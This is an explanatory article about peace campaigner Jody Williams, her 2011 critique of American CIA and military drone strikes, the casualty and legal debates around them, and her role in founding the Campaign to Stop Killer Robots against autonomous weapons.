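# Jody Williams on armed drones and the slide toward robotic warfare

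## How did Jody Williams come to write about armed drones, and what followed?

Jody Williams is an American peace campaigner who shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, the coalition she had coordinated. In spring 2011 she published a long article criticising how the United States used armed drones to kill suspected militants, especially in the Central Intelligence Agency's (CIA) secret programme. While researching it, she found plans for weapons that would choose and attack targets on their own. She then helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty against such weapons. She argues that the CIA's drone killings are illegal and immoral, that armed drones are forerunners of machines that kill without a human decision, and that distance and automation make wars easier to start.

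Williams grew up in small-town Vermont and joined her first public protest, against the Vietnam War, in May 1970 as a 19-year-old student. In Nobel Prize Outreach's *Jody Williams*, a podcast interview recorded in 2014, she recalled that the war ended her belief that her country only ever used its power for good. She worked for more than a decade on the wars in Central America, mostly El Salvador's, and tried but failed to get the groups active there to coordinate. Her second attempt at a coalition, the landmine campaign of 1992 to 1997, succeeded. According to the Nobel Women's Initiative's *Jody Williams*, she was the campaign's only employee while it grew from two organisations to more than 1,300, and in 1997 governments agreed a treaty banning antipersonnel mines. In 2006 she co-founded the Nobel Women's Initiative, in which female peace laureates support women's peace groups, and she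 still chairs it.

### Armed drones and the person who fires

An armed drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries weapons and flies under remote control, with a person deciding when to fire. The best-known models when Williams was writing were the Predator and the Reaper, both made by the American company General Atomics. The Predator entered service over Bosnia in 1995, and the Americans hurriedly fitted it with missiles after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In November 2002 the CIA used one to kill six people in Yemen, in its first covert drone strike outside a declared conflict zone. The Reaper, which began strikes in Afghanistan in 2007, could carry up to four Hellfire missiles and two laser-guided bombs.

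Williams (2011), in *Borderless Battlefield*, described how drone strikes worked. Ground crews at airfields in Iraq and Afghanistan launched the military's drones. Pilots more than 7,000 miles away, at bases such as Creech in Nevada, then flew them over a satellite link. A pilot watched the target on a screen through cameras in the aircraft's nose, fired the missiles from the same computer, saw them hit, and drove home to dinner at the end of the day. The CIA flew its own drones from its headquarters in Langley, Virginia. So the person who fired might be a member of the air force or a civilian, and much of Williams's legal case depends on that difference.

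Many of these strikes were targeted killings. Williams took her definition of the term from a 2010 report by Philip Alston, then the United Nations' investigator of unlawful executions. He described targeted killing as deliberate, premeditated lethal force by a state or organised armed group against a specific person who is not in the killer's custody. Williams was concerned with killings by states. International law does not define the term, so calling a strike a targeted killing leaves open whether it was lawful. Williams usually calls the CIA's drone killings "extrajudicial executions", meaning killings by a state without legal process, which are unlawful by definition.

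A drone of this kind has a "human in the loop" (Williams and many of her sources write "man in the loop"), meaning that a person, however far away, must decide whether to fire at each target. A fully autonomous weapon, in the definition that Heller (2023) uses, is a robotic weapon that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. The difference depends on who decides to fire and has little to do with who steers, so a drone that follows a preprogrammed route still has a human in the loop if a person must approve each shot.

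Some weapons fall in between, with a human "on the loop" who supervises the machine and can stop it. In November 2012, on Democracy Now!'s *Killer Robots*, Steve Goose, then director of the arms division at Human Rights Watch, discussed one that the South Korean company Samsung Techwin had built to replace human guards. A person could still override its decisions, but Goose doubted that anyone would. Williams said on the same programme that people who hear "killer robots" automatically think of drones, but that with a drone, "a human being has to fire on the target."

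### The "Model T"

Williams gave her fullest account of this discovery in the 2014 interview. She was writing about the American military, the CIA, their contractors and drones when she read that drones would soon look like "the Model T" of advanced weaponry. The Model T was the Ford that brought cars to a mass market, and it was crude compared with later cars. By this comparison, the Predator was a primitive early product, to be followed by weapons that decided for themselves whom to kill. Williams said she was "horrified and terrified", and she went into her kitchen and started talking to her husband about it.

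Williams met her husband, Steve Goose, while they were both working to ban landmines. He later helped lead the coalition behind the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions, bombs that scatter smaller bombs over a wide area. Human Rights Watch's *Stephen Goose* lists him as head of its arms division from 2002 to 2024. Williams set about convincing him that they should call together organisations they knew from earlier campaigns and form a steering committee.

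She also told him that killer robots scared her more than nuclear weapons. At school she had practised "duck and cover", crawling under her desk and rolling into a ball in case of nuclear attack. Her family had little money, and as a girl she hoped that if they ever got some, they would spend it on a backyard bomb shelter rather than a matching skirt and sweater. Nuclear war was the worst thing she knew, and she was startled to find something that frightened her more. She based the comparison on revulsion rather than numbers of dead, telling Nobel Prize Outreach that it made her ill to think that countries which see themselves as doing the right thing would build weapons that kill people on their own and consider that acceptable.

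The article supports her account. In its conclusion, Williams wrote that people consider the Predator and Reaper the "Model Ts" of unmanned weapons, quoting the phrase without naming its source. She also quoted a summary of a 2008 meeting of officers and researchers at Harvard, which likened the Predator to the Wright brothers' first aeroplane. Most of the article deals with the law, secrecy and civilian deaths surrounding existing drone programmes. Only a short section near the end discusses weapons with no one in the loop, which she wrote "should be banned outright". She had therefore published the later campaign's main demand about a year and a half before the campaign existed.

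She had told much the same story at a conference of NGOs in London in April 2013. According to Wareham (2013), *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, she recalled first finding out about the weapons while "writing an article about drones a couple of years ago". The two accounts agree with each other and with a dated publication, and there is no good reason to doubt them on this point. It is less clear how much the campaign owed to her discovery.

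### Who raised the alarm first

Several people had been pushing the issue for years, although Williams said in 2014 that she had thought nobody would deal with it unless she and Goose pushed. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, had been warning about autonomous weapons in the press since 2007. In 2009 he and three other academics, Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). Sharkey told the London conference that the effort had mostly felt "like shouting down a wind tunnel". Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, wrote in the campaign's *Campaigners Kit* (2020) that roboticists and artificial intelligence experts were the first to raise the alarm.

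Williams knew of Sharkey's work before she published. Her notes cite his 2009 newspaper article "March of the Killer Robots" as the source for a forecast of drone spending. That headline appeared two years before her own article, so she did not coin the term "killer robots", although the political scientists Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019) wrote in *'Targeting Lethal Weapons'* that she did, citing an interview with Wareham.

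Charli Carpenter, a political scientist who had followed the issue since 2007, listed other forerunners on the blog Duck of Minerva in November 2012. Some scholars had been calling for a ban since at least 2004. ICRAC had proposed a norm against autonomous weapons at a meeting in Berlin in 2010. In spring 2012, Article 36, a small British disarmament group, had become the first NGO to suggest an outright ban. But Carpenter thought the turning point came when Human Rights Watch took up the cause. Her research had convinced her that the involvement of Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross best explains which weapons campaigns become prominent.

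That is also the thesis of her book *"Lost" Causes*, which includes autonomous weapons as one of its three case studies. Carpenter (2014) wrote in *Charli Carpenter's "Lost" Causes* that the book more broadly examines why global advocacy networks take up some issues and not others. She attributes this to relationships and power within the networks. She found that both of the big organisations at first rejected killer robots as an issue because it seemed too much like science fiction. By her account, this began to change in September 2011, when Jakob Kellenberger, the president of the Red Cross committee, made autonomous weapons a respectable subject by discussing them in a speech.

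Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen doubt that the speech had much effect. Kellenberger had also asked his audience to consider whether such weapons might harm fewer civilians, which falls short of calling for a ban. They point instead to competition between NGOs. Wareham told them that autonomous weapons first appeared in an internal Human Rights Watch planning memo in October 2011, which circulated for about a year "with no particular urgency". Article 36 published its call for a ban on 5 March 2012, and Human Rights Watch began work on a report soon afterwards. In their view, Human Rights Watch acted then to avoid losing control of the issue, and a small circle of veterans from the landmine and cluster munition campaigns then shaped the new coalition around methods they already knew.

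Williams's version can be true alongside either of these. The memo dates from about half a year after her article, which is consistent with her having been trying to persuade Goose but does not prove it. In a 2020 interview with the writers' group Collective 20, Wareham said that the subject had been on a list of things the arms division wanted to tackle for years, and that in 2011 the staff realised they had to act. She called Williams "a key proponent of the campaign" but did not call her its originator. When Human Rights Watch retold the history in 2020, it started with Sharkey's warnings and did not mention Williams.

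On this evidence, others saw the danger and wanted a ban before Williams did, although she called for one in print about a year before Article 36 did. Unlike ICRAC's academics, she had long experience of building coalitions and direct access to the organisation whose support Carpenter considers decisive. She claimed little more than that herself, saying in 2014 that some groups had made statements, "but nobody was bringing people together to work on it."

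### From New York to Geneva

Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* dates the founding meeting in New York to 19 October 2012. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Our first year of campaigning* names seven founders: ICRAC, Article 36, Human Rights Watch, the Dutch peace group IKV Pax Christi, Mines Action Canada, the Nobel Women's Initiative and the Pugwash Conferences, an association of scientists. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen instead give 17 November and a different list of founders, and Williams later wrote of nine organisations in VICE's *The Inevitabilities of Killer Robots*. The campaign's own early records are the safer guide, and its steering committee had grown to nine by the public launch.

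On 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots*, the first detailed NGO report on the subject. Goose edited it and Williams commented extensively on it. Two days later, the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons, the first such policy from any government. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the artificial intelligence researcher Stuart Russell recalled a "puzzling email" from February 2013 in which Human Rights Watch asked him to support a campaign against killer robots.

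*Losing Humanity* also narrowed the subject. Carpenter noted on Duck of Minerva that people had until then tended to conflate worries about autonomous weapons with worries about drones. The report distinguished between weapons with a human in, on and out of the loop, and concentrated on the last group. The campaign thus did not address drone strikes, although Williams's involvement had grown out of an article against them. Goose told the London conference that "this is beyond drones."

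About 65 campaigners from 30 NGOs attended that conference on 22 April 2013. Williams reminded them that the landmine campaign had also held its first NGO meeting in London, twenty years earlier, when people called its goal a "utopian dream". The coalition launched publicly the next day, with a "friendly" robot handing out bumper stickers in Parliament Square. The coalition called for a ban on developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons before any army had them.

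Governments responded quickly. A week after the launch, Christof Heyns, Alston's successor at the United Nations, published a report in which he urged every country to suspend work on such weapons. Twenty states discussed the report at the Human Rights Council on 30 May, and only Britain openly opposed a ban. On 15 November 2013, the 117 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular arms such as blinding lasers, agreed to hold four days of expert talks. The CCW works by consensus, so a single objection would have stopped them. Most delegations wanted the talks to exclude remotely piloted drones.

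The talks opened in Geneva in May 2014, thirteen months after the launch. Shortly beforehand, Williams said the speed had startled her. Carpenter, writing on Duck of Minerva from one of the Geneva meetings, thought the issue had reached the world's agenda faster than perhaps any earlier disarmament cause. The coalition has kept growing and now has more than 300 member organisations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* page. But Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) concluded that more than eight years of CCW meetings had failed to produce even voluntary commitments, and urged governments to negotiate a treaty in another forum.

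## What did she say was wrong with American drone strikes?

In *Borderless Battlefield*, which appeared in the International Journal of Intelligence Ethics, Williams first distinguishes two American drone programmes. The military ran one openly in Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was at war. The CIA ran the other in secret, mostly in Pakistan, and disclosed neither its targets nor a full legal justification. She thought the two programmes were merging, which would make it harder to hold anyone to the law.

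Her evidence came from American newspapers and a Senate report. In October 2010 the Washington Post reported that the military was lending the CIA armed drones to hit targets in Pakistan that American troops in Afghanistan could not reach. Bruce Riedel, a counterterrorism expert at the Brookings Institution, told the paper that a tool for killing top terrorists had become almost a counterinsurgency weapon. In Yemen the military controlled the drones itself, through its secretive Joint Special Operations Command, in a campaign that began in December 2009 without any announcement.

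The Senate report described a military target list of 367 people, about 50 of them Afghan drug traffickers believed to finance the Taliban. To target a trafficker, the military needed two verifiable human sources and further evidence of a link to the insurgency, and it could kill that person only "on the battlefield". Williams inferred that the CIA probably pursued the traffickers elsewhere, sparing the military the legal trouble. She had no direct evidence for this, though the lending of drones and the campaign in Yemen are well documented.

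### Counting the dead

Since the CIA published no casualty figures, Williams relied on the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank that tallied deaths from press reports. For 222 strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 24 January 2011, it counted 1,374 to 2,189 people killed, of whom reporters had described 1,097 to 1,754 as militants. That leaves 277 to 435 others, or about 20 percent of the dead at either end of the range. Williams gives the foundation's own figure of 21 percent. She took the figures as proof of very high civilian casualties, but the remainder includes everyone whom reporters did not call a militant, and it is unclear who these people were.

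A rival count found the same share of reported militants but classified the people nobody could identify differently. The Jamestown Foundation's *New Light on the Accuracy of the CIA’s Predator Drone Campaign* covers 144 strikes and 1,372 deaths up to June 2010. Press reports described 80 percent of the dead as militants or suspected militants. The paper counted as civilians only women, children under 13 and people whom the reports specifically identified as uninvolved, who came to 68 people, or 5 percent. It classed the remaining 15 percent as "unknowns".

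Williams also quoted two more extreme estimates. In May 2009 David Kilcullen and Andrew Exum, both former military men, wrote in the New York Times that strikes had killed about 14 terrorist leaders in three years and, according to Pakistani sources, some 700 civilians. They called this a "hit rate" of 2 percent. The calculation compares leaders with civilians and leaves out ordinary fighters. Kilcullen and Exum thought the strikes had probably killed more militants and fewer civilians than the Pakistani press reported, and Williams quoted them saying so.

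At the other extreme, an anonymous American official told the same newspaper in December 2009 that two years of strikes had killed more than 400 fighters and only 20 civilians. Long War Journal's *Low civilian casualties in US air campaign in Pakistan* (2009) quotes the newspaper's comparison of independent counts. New America estimated at the time that strikes had killed at least 250 civilians and 500 militants since 2006, so a third of the dead were civilians. The Long War Journal, a website that tracks the strikes, counted 94 civilians and 885 militants, which puts civilians at about a tenth of the dead.

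Williams found the hunt for Baitullah Mehsud, the leader of the Pakistani Taliban, the most egregious case. About sixteen strikes missed him before one killed him at his father-in-law's house on 5 August 2009. That strike also killed his wife, his father-in-law, an uncle who was giving him an intravenous drip, and several others, including bodyguards. Across all the strikes in the hunt, between 207 and 321 other people died. Williams cites that total as evidence that the attacks were disproportionate, but it does not separate civilians from fighters. International humanitarian law also judges each attack separately, weighing the civilian harm its planners expected against the military gain. The total raises a serious question about how the CIA decided when to fire, which only the agency's records could answer.

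The civilian share was mostly lower in later counts. By January 2014, according to Nasir (2014), New America had counted 258 to 307 civilians among 2,080 to 3,428 dead in 370 strikes, or roughly one in ten. That total for the whole decade was smaller than the number of non-militants in the figures Williams used, which covered only the first seven years. New America had apparently stopped counting the unidentified dead as civilians, since it now listed about 200 to 330 people as neither civilians nor militants. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London-based group that also sent researchers into the field, found more civilian deaths. Common Dreams (2015) gives its total to the end of January 2015 as 416 to 959 civilians, including at least 168 children, among 2,438 to 3,942 dead. In June 2014, Micah Zenko of the Council on Foreign Relations averaged the counts of the three main trackers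 and got 376 civilians among 2,878 dead, or 13 percent.

The American government finally published its own totals in July 2016. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016) covers 473 strikes between January 2009 and the end of 2015, in countries other than Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. It lists 2,372 to 2,581 dead combatants and 64 to 116 dead non-combatants, which puts the civilian share of deaths at 2 to 5 percent. Non-governmental organisations estimated from just over 200 to just over 900 civilian deaths for the same period.

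ODNI attributed the gap to intelligence that outsiders lacked and to false reports that terrorist groups had planted in local media. It also said it had counted doubtful cases as non-combatants. But it gave no breakdown by country, year or strike, so nobody outside the government could check the totals. Its definition of a non-combatant also excluded anyone whom the United States could target in "national self-defense", so a death might be left out of the civilian total because of the legal theory that Williams rejected. The journalist Chris Woods also traced the controversy over numbers to America's elastic definition of who could be a target, according to The Intercept's (2015) summary of his history of the drone war.

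The independent trackers support Williams's belief that the strikes killed hundreds of civilians. Her figure of 21 percent is probably too high as a share of known civilians, although it is within the Bureau's range.

### Secret lists and unnamed targets

Williams objected as much to the secrecy as to the deaths. The CIA kept secret both the names on its target list and how it chose them. It could also fire on people it could not name if surveillance of their movements and habits, or "pattern of life", suggested they were militants. John Radsan, a former CIA lawyer, told Der Spiegel that President George W. Bush seemed to have delegated his power to order a killing to the CIA's director, who delegated it to the head of the agency's Counterterrorist Center. That official was neither elected nor confirmed by the Senate.

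She was also troubled by the role of private companies, and suggested that their employees helped to decide whom to kill. Peter Singer, an expert on military robots at Brookings, told Congress in March 2010 that contractors did 75 percent of the maintenance and weapons loading for systems like the Predator. This shows that the strikes depended on private firms, but it is weak evidence that their employees helped to choose the targets.

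In early 2010 Obama administration officials disclosed that they had put Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen who preached jihad from Yemen, on the target list. Williams quoted the New York Times, which reported that intelligence agencies would have needed a court warrant to eavesdrop on him but did not need a judge's approval to kill him. His father sued with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union, and the government argued that the case would expose state secrets. Williams wrote as though the suit were still under way, but a federal judge had dismissed it in December 2010, ruling that the father had no standing and that the matter belonged to the elected branches. The United States killed Awlaki in Yemen in September 2011, a few months after her article appeared.

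### Was there a war?

Her main legal argument was that the United States was not at war in Pakistan, Yemen or Somalia. In a war, a soldier may kill an enemy fighter without warning. Outside war, a state must follow the stricter rules that bind the police, and may generally kill only to stop an immediate threat to life. Williams took her test for what counts as a war from the International Law Association, whose committee of eighteen experts spent five years studying hundreds of violent situations since 1945. In 2010 the association concluded that an armed conflict requires organised armed groups and fighting of some intensity. By that test, announcing a "global war on terror" does not create a war, and a terrorist far from any fighting is a criminal suspect.

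American officials had once said something similar about an ally. In July 2001 Martin Indyk, the ambassador to Israel, said of Israel's targeted killings: "They are extrajudicial killings, and we do not support that." After the CIA's first strike in Yemen the following year, the State Department said that it still opposed Israel's policy but that its reasons for doing so might not apply elsewhere.

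Mary Ellen O'Connell, a law professor at Notre Dame whose work Williams relied on throughout, also rejected the argument that the United States could claim self-defence if there was no war. The International Court of Justice held in 1986, in a case Nicaragua brought against the United States, that only an armed attack triggers the right to use force in self-defence. O'Connell added that a state may use significant force only on the territory of a country responsible for the attack, and Pakistan was not responsible for September 11. Alston, the UN investigator, warned of "chaos" if other states claimed the same right to kill anyone they considered a terrorist.

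Pakistan's conduct complicates this argument. Williams noted that CIA drones flew from Shamsi, a base inside the country. *'Enemy KIA'*, a late 2025 CNN report by Cohen, Bertrand and colleagues, cites a former American intelligence official who recalled that Washington at first asked permission for strikes and that Pakistan never refused. A government that agrees to a strike on its soil can hardly call it aggression, but its consent does not take away the target's right to life.

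Williams also argued that CIA officers had no right to fight even in a genuine war. The laws of war protect soldiers from prosecution for killing enemy fighters. CIA officers wear no uniform and are outside the military chain of command, so O'Connell considered them unlawful combatants, like the militants they were hunting. David Glazier, a former navy officer who teaches law, told Congress in April 2010 that any country where their missiles landed could in theory prosecute them.

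The government seems to have noticed the danger. American forces captured Omar Khadr in Afghanistan in 2002, when he was 15, and accused him of killing a soldier with a grenade. Under the original rules of the Guantánamo military commissions, any killing by an unlawful combatant was a war crime. Alston said that officials had reportedly changed those rules because the State Department saw that they would also make the CIA's drone operators war criminals. The episode is embarrassing for Washington, but it does not prove that the operators committed war crimes. A person who kills without a soldier's immunity can be charged with ordinary murder without having broken the laws of war. The argument about CIA operators also assumes that a war existed, which her main argument denies, so she can use it only as a fallback. It also does not cover the strikes in Yemen that uniformed personnel carried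 out.

### The case for the strikes

Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, gave the Obama administration's answer in 2010. He argued that the United States was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda, the Taliban and their allies, and that a state at war or acting in legitimate self-defence does not have to give its targets legal process before killing them. In his view, this held even when the target was a particular commander. He regarded it as lawful, for example, that American pilots in 1943 hunted down the aircraft carrying Admiral Yamamoto, who had planned the attack on Pearl Harbor. He also argued that more precise weapons only make it easier to spare bystanders.

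Koh's argument is a good answer to the claim that a killing is unlawful because a drone was used or because the target was named on a list. It does not establish that the war extends to every country al-Qaeda's members enter, the claim Williams objected to most. Koh also called the procedures for choosing targets "extremely robust". But in April 2016, in a remark quoted by the campaign group Reprieve, President Obama admitted that the legal and command structures around the drones had been "under-developed" in the first couple of years of his presidency.

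Kenneth Anderson, a law professor at American University, defended the strikes but agreed with Williams that the government should explain them. He urged it to declare that it was acting in self-defence, rather than extend the law of armed conflict to places without a war, and he wanted Congress to put the CIA's power to use force into law. These steps would have answered part of her complaint about accountability. But Anderson also wanted a justification broad enough for future presidents to use in conflicts unrelated to al-Qaeda, which Williams saw as rewriting the law to fit the killings.

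Williams did not discuss the moral case for using drones that the philosopher Bradley Strawser made in "Moral Predators" (2010). He argued that no one may order another person to take a deadly risk unless the risk helps to achieve some good that safer means could not. A commander who has a bomb-disposal robot should therefore not send a soldier to defuse a bomb by hand. Likewise, he argued, if a military mission is just and a drone can do it as well as a piloted aircraft, the state has a duty to use the drone. Williams granted that drones can save American lives, but complained that people said so to shut down discussion. She also quoted the magazine Christian Century, which held that an army should risk its own fighters before enemy civilians. Strawser could accept this, since the duty he described lapses if drones are worse at sparing civilians. His argument does not justify a killing that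 is unjust to begin with, but it gives Williams a reason to compare drones with piloted aircraft or ground raids, which she never did in any detail.

Better records could settle some of these disputes, such as how many civilians died, what evidence put a person on the list, and what contractors did. But even if the CIA opened every file, lawyers would still disagree about whether a state can be at war with a network spread over several countries, how far self-defence extends, and whether intelligence officers may take part in the fighting.

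### Obama and Bush

At a women's peace conference in The Hague in 2015, Williams said that Obama had authorised more drone strikes in his first three months than Bush had in eight years. Truthout's *Nobel Laureates Call on “Militaristic” United States to Renew Pledge* quoted her and repeated the claim in its introduction. Her own article contradicts the claim, listing 42 strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2008 and 53 in all of 2009. For the claim to hold, more than four-fifths of the 2009 strikes would have had to fall in Obama's first three months.

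Williams had written in 2011 that Obama authorised more strikes in Pakistan in 2009 than Bush had in all his years in office. The Bureau's figures narrowly support this: it counted 52 strikes under Bush and 54 in 2009. Neither count includes the military's strikes in Afghanistan and Iraq. Williams was right that Obama greatly expanded the covert campaign. By 2015 he had ordered about ten times as many strikes as Bush, according to The Week's *George W. Bush launched 50 drone strikes. Obama has launched 500*.

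### American policy in 2026

Presidents have since tightened and loosened the rules by memorandum. According to Kokotakis (2023), the rules President Biden signed in October 2022 required operators to have the president's permission to strike suspected militants outside conventional war zones, and "near certainty" that no civilian would be harmed. President Trump cancelled those rules on 30 January 2025 and restored the ones from his first term, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). The following month Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave commanders more freedom to choose their targets. An official told CBS News (*Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*) that the change could weaken terrorist groups faster but raised the risk of civilian deaths.

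Trump also extended the killings to suspected drug smugglers. The military began destroying boats in the Caribbean in September 2025 and later did the same in the eastern Pacific. By 30 November 2026 it had disclosed 73 strikes, which killed at least 246 people, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). Drones with Hellfire missiles carried out most of the early attacks. Cohen and colleagues reported that officials had told Congress they did not know the names of the dead and did not need to identify individuals before killing them. Williams had condemned this practice in the Pakistan strikes. In 2009, though, the military at least needed evidence linking a trafficker to the Taliban insurgency.

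The White House justifies the boat strikes by citing the president's constitutional powers and the right of self-defence. It says the traffickers have "poisoned countless American lives" but identifies no armed attack, which self-defence requires under O'Connell's reading of the Nicaragua case. The government has openly claimed self-defence in a conflict unrelated to al-Qaeda, much as Anderson wanted future presidents to be able to do. But Cohen and colleagues found that it kept its list of 24 targeted cartels and criminal groups secret. Britain stopped sharing intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it considered the attacks illegal.

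In June 2026 the United States killed Héctor Guerrero Flores, the leader of the Tren de Aragua gang, at a compound in Venezuela. He faced criminal charges in New York, and the State Department had offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest, according to DW's *US, Venezuela say Tren de Aragua leader killed in strike* (2026). Venezuela's government called the attack a joint operation. In *Key Questions on U.S. Killing Tren de Aragua Leader Inside Venezuela*, Bridgeman, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) asked whether the attack was murder or an extrajudicial killing.

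Secrecy about the dead also persists. In August 2026 the Pentagon told Congress that it had "a strong record of compliance with the law of war", which Human Rights Watch disputed in *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026). Two months later, Zahn (2026) wrote in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* that the military had still not accounted for dozens of people it harmed in 2025. Some of the strongest criticism now comes from former officers. Melissa Bert, a retired Coast Guard rear admiral, urged Congress in *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea* (2026) to use the annual defence bill to end the boat strikes. She describes them in the same terms that Williams used for the CIA's strikes.

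## Are armed drones a step toward weapons that choose their own targets?

A person fired every missile that Williams condemned in her 2011 article. In its closing pages, she said she thought the drones already in use were leading to weapons that would fire without one. She noted that drones increasingly flew preprogrammed missions by themselves, and that there were plans for combat aircraft with no operators at all. She wrote that a world of machines fighting independently of people was "at the very beginning of a work in progress."

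She restated the idea several times over the next five years. On Democracy Now! in November 2012 she called the drone "a precursor to killer robots". In 2015, in Democracy Now!'s *Nobel Peace Prize Laureate Launches Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, she asked viewers to imagine a drone that took off, decided by itself that a whole room was a target, and blew it up. A year later, in *'Machines can't make life & death decisions'*, she told Mitra (2016) that surveillance drones came first and did not seem too horrifying, but then armies armed them and used them "for murder". She thought countries like her own had expected to go "from drone to drone to drone without people really knowing".

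Williams made three claims, which she rarely separated. The technical claim is that an armed drone becomes a fully autonomous weapon once someone removes the human decision. The institutional claim is that companies and armies are pushing for that change, and the political claim is that the public lets each step happen and then gets used to it. Any one of these could be true even if the others were false.

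### The same machine without the operator

Williams's 2015 example changes only the drone's programming. But without an operator, something else must find and recognise the target. Goose explained in 2012 that engineers would give the robot sensors and an algorithm of choices. Sharkey, the roboticist, said on the same programme that nothing in artificial intelligence could distinguish a little girl pointing an ice cream from someone pointing a rifle. If he was right, engineers could have made a drone of that time kill without a human decision, but could not have made it obey the laws of war. That is enough to support Williams's claim, since she feared a machine that kills indiscriminately.

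Drones were not the only precursors to autonomous weapons. Williams also used that word for South Korea's border sentry, which she thought could become autonomous at the flick of a switch. At least one weapon that selects its own targets is older than the armed Predator. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it, without anyone approving that particular target. It attacks equipment rather than people, but it shows that autonomous weapons did not have to develop from remotely piloted drones.

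### Contractors and "military necessity"

Williams thought money was driving the change. The Pentagon's yearly budget for developing and buying drones rose from $1.7 billion in fiscal year 2006 to $4.5 billion in 2010, while its stock of drones grew from fewer than 3,000 to more than 6,500. Emergency war budgets let new companies sell quickly assembled systems without the usual checks. One participant at the 2008 Harvard meeting said, "Technology is pushing our doctrine," meaning that what engineers could build was shaping the military's ideas about how to fight.

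These figures show a boom in drones, but a company can profit from it without removing the operator. Williams had better evidence of a move toward autonomy in a defence contractor's argument that the military had "little choice" but to pursue robots. The contractor said robots could spare soldiers' lives, that the first country to have them would gain enormous advantages, and that letting a rival get them first would be unacceptable. Goose added that full autonomy was the ultimate goal in many Pentagon planning documents.

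In her article for VICE, Williams argued that this reasoning would lead to "the creation of military necessity where none yet exists". No army had yet fielded a fully autonomous weapon, so no army could say it needed one, but once one army fielded one, the others would have a reason to follow.

Armed drones have spread much as Williams feared. Owuamanam (2026), a humanitarian worker writing on the Red Cross committee's blog, counts more than forty countries with them, up from fewer than ten in 2010, and more than sixty-five non-state armed groups with drones of some kind. Williams was premature when she told Mitra in 2016 that 40 nations had lethal drones. Her 2011 article gave a similar number for countries that were developing or acquiring drones of any kind.

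### Would anyone notice?

The early history fits Williams's political claim fairly well. Surveillance drones had been flying for decades, but they were used for covert killing within about a year of being armed. The step to autonomy was much less secret, since Williams could read about it and governments were soon discussing it.

The use of human operators may also have slowed the move toward weapons that choose their own targets. In 2015, Williams summed up the American defence of drones as "There's a human involved in real-time killing." A government that defends armed drones this way has made it harder for itself to justify weapons that have no human operator.

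Her more convincing example of gradual acceptance came from policing. North Dakota had recently allowed its police to arm drones with "less than lethal" weapons such as tasers, tear gas and rubber bullets. "What will come next?" she asked in VICE. She expected that if autonomous weapons reached the battlefield, police forces would eventually use them too.

Williams believed that campaigning could still make a difference, despite the power of money, rivalry and habit. She said talk of inevitability was "meant to have a deadening effect" on people who might otherwise act, and that autonomous weapons would become inevitable only if everyone who objected to them did nothing. She had made the same point in 2011, when she wrote that the future was "not etched in stone".

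This is consistent, because she was predicting what would happen without a ban. That condition also makes the prediction hard to refute, since she could credit the campaign if the weapons never appeared. States have occasionally stopped a weapon before its use spread, and Owuamanam gives the example of the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. But armies probably had much less to gain from blinding lasers than from robots that could fight in place of their soldiers.

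### Why she did not seek a ban on armed drones

Williams considered drones both a means of murder and a precursor of something worse, but she sought a treaty only against autonomous weapons.

Goose gave the reasoning in 2012. Human Rights Watch had extensively criticised the Obama administration's drone strikes, but it objected to how the government used the aircraft. A drone operator can refuse to fire, and a government can change its rules. Goose thought the problem with a fully autonomous weapon was "the nature of the weapon", because no algorithm could make the judgements that international humanitarian law requires. A ban makes sense for a weapon that nobody can use lawfully, and he and Williams had made the same argument about landmines.

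The anti-war writer David Swanson was not persuaded. In *Her Name Is Jody Williams*, his 2013 review of her memoir, he wrote that a family hit by Hellfire missiles "simply will not care whether a human pressed the button". He argued that people living under drones already felt such revulsion that autonomy could hardly add to it. He asked why the movement should not seek to ban all armed drones, or war itself.

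According to Swanson's review, the United States wanted an exemption during the landmine campaign for "smart" mines, which would switch themselves off when a war ended. Williams refused, and Swanson thought a campaign against "dumb" mines alone would have achieved nothing. A ban on autonomous drones alone looks rather like the half-measure she rejected, a comparison that could have helped Swanson's argument. Goose could reply that a smart mine still kills whoever steps on it while it is active, whereas a drone operator can see a child and hold fire.

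Swanson is right about the victims. The human decision matters more because someone can stop a strike beforehand or answer for it afterwards. Williams relied heavily on this point in 2015, when she asked whether the programmer or the manufacturer would be responsible for an autonomous drone's killings, since nobody could put the drone on trial. Yet she also complained that nobody had answered for the deaths in Pakistan, although people had fired every missile. Keeping a human in the loop makes accountability possible, but the CIA's programme shows that it does little to guarantee it.

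Her technical claim also makes the narrower ban harder to enforce. If new software can turn a permitted drone into a prohibited one, inspectors cannot tell the two apart by looking at the aircraft. This is a stronger argument for Swanson's ban than the one he gave. An International Campaign to Ban Weaponized Drones has since drafted a treaty, according to an appeal in Common Dreams. In a version on MR Online, the campaigners warn that mistakes and civilian deaths will increase as AI takes over targeting and launch decisions. They are using something close to Williams's precursor claim to support the wider ban, which she did not seek.

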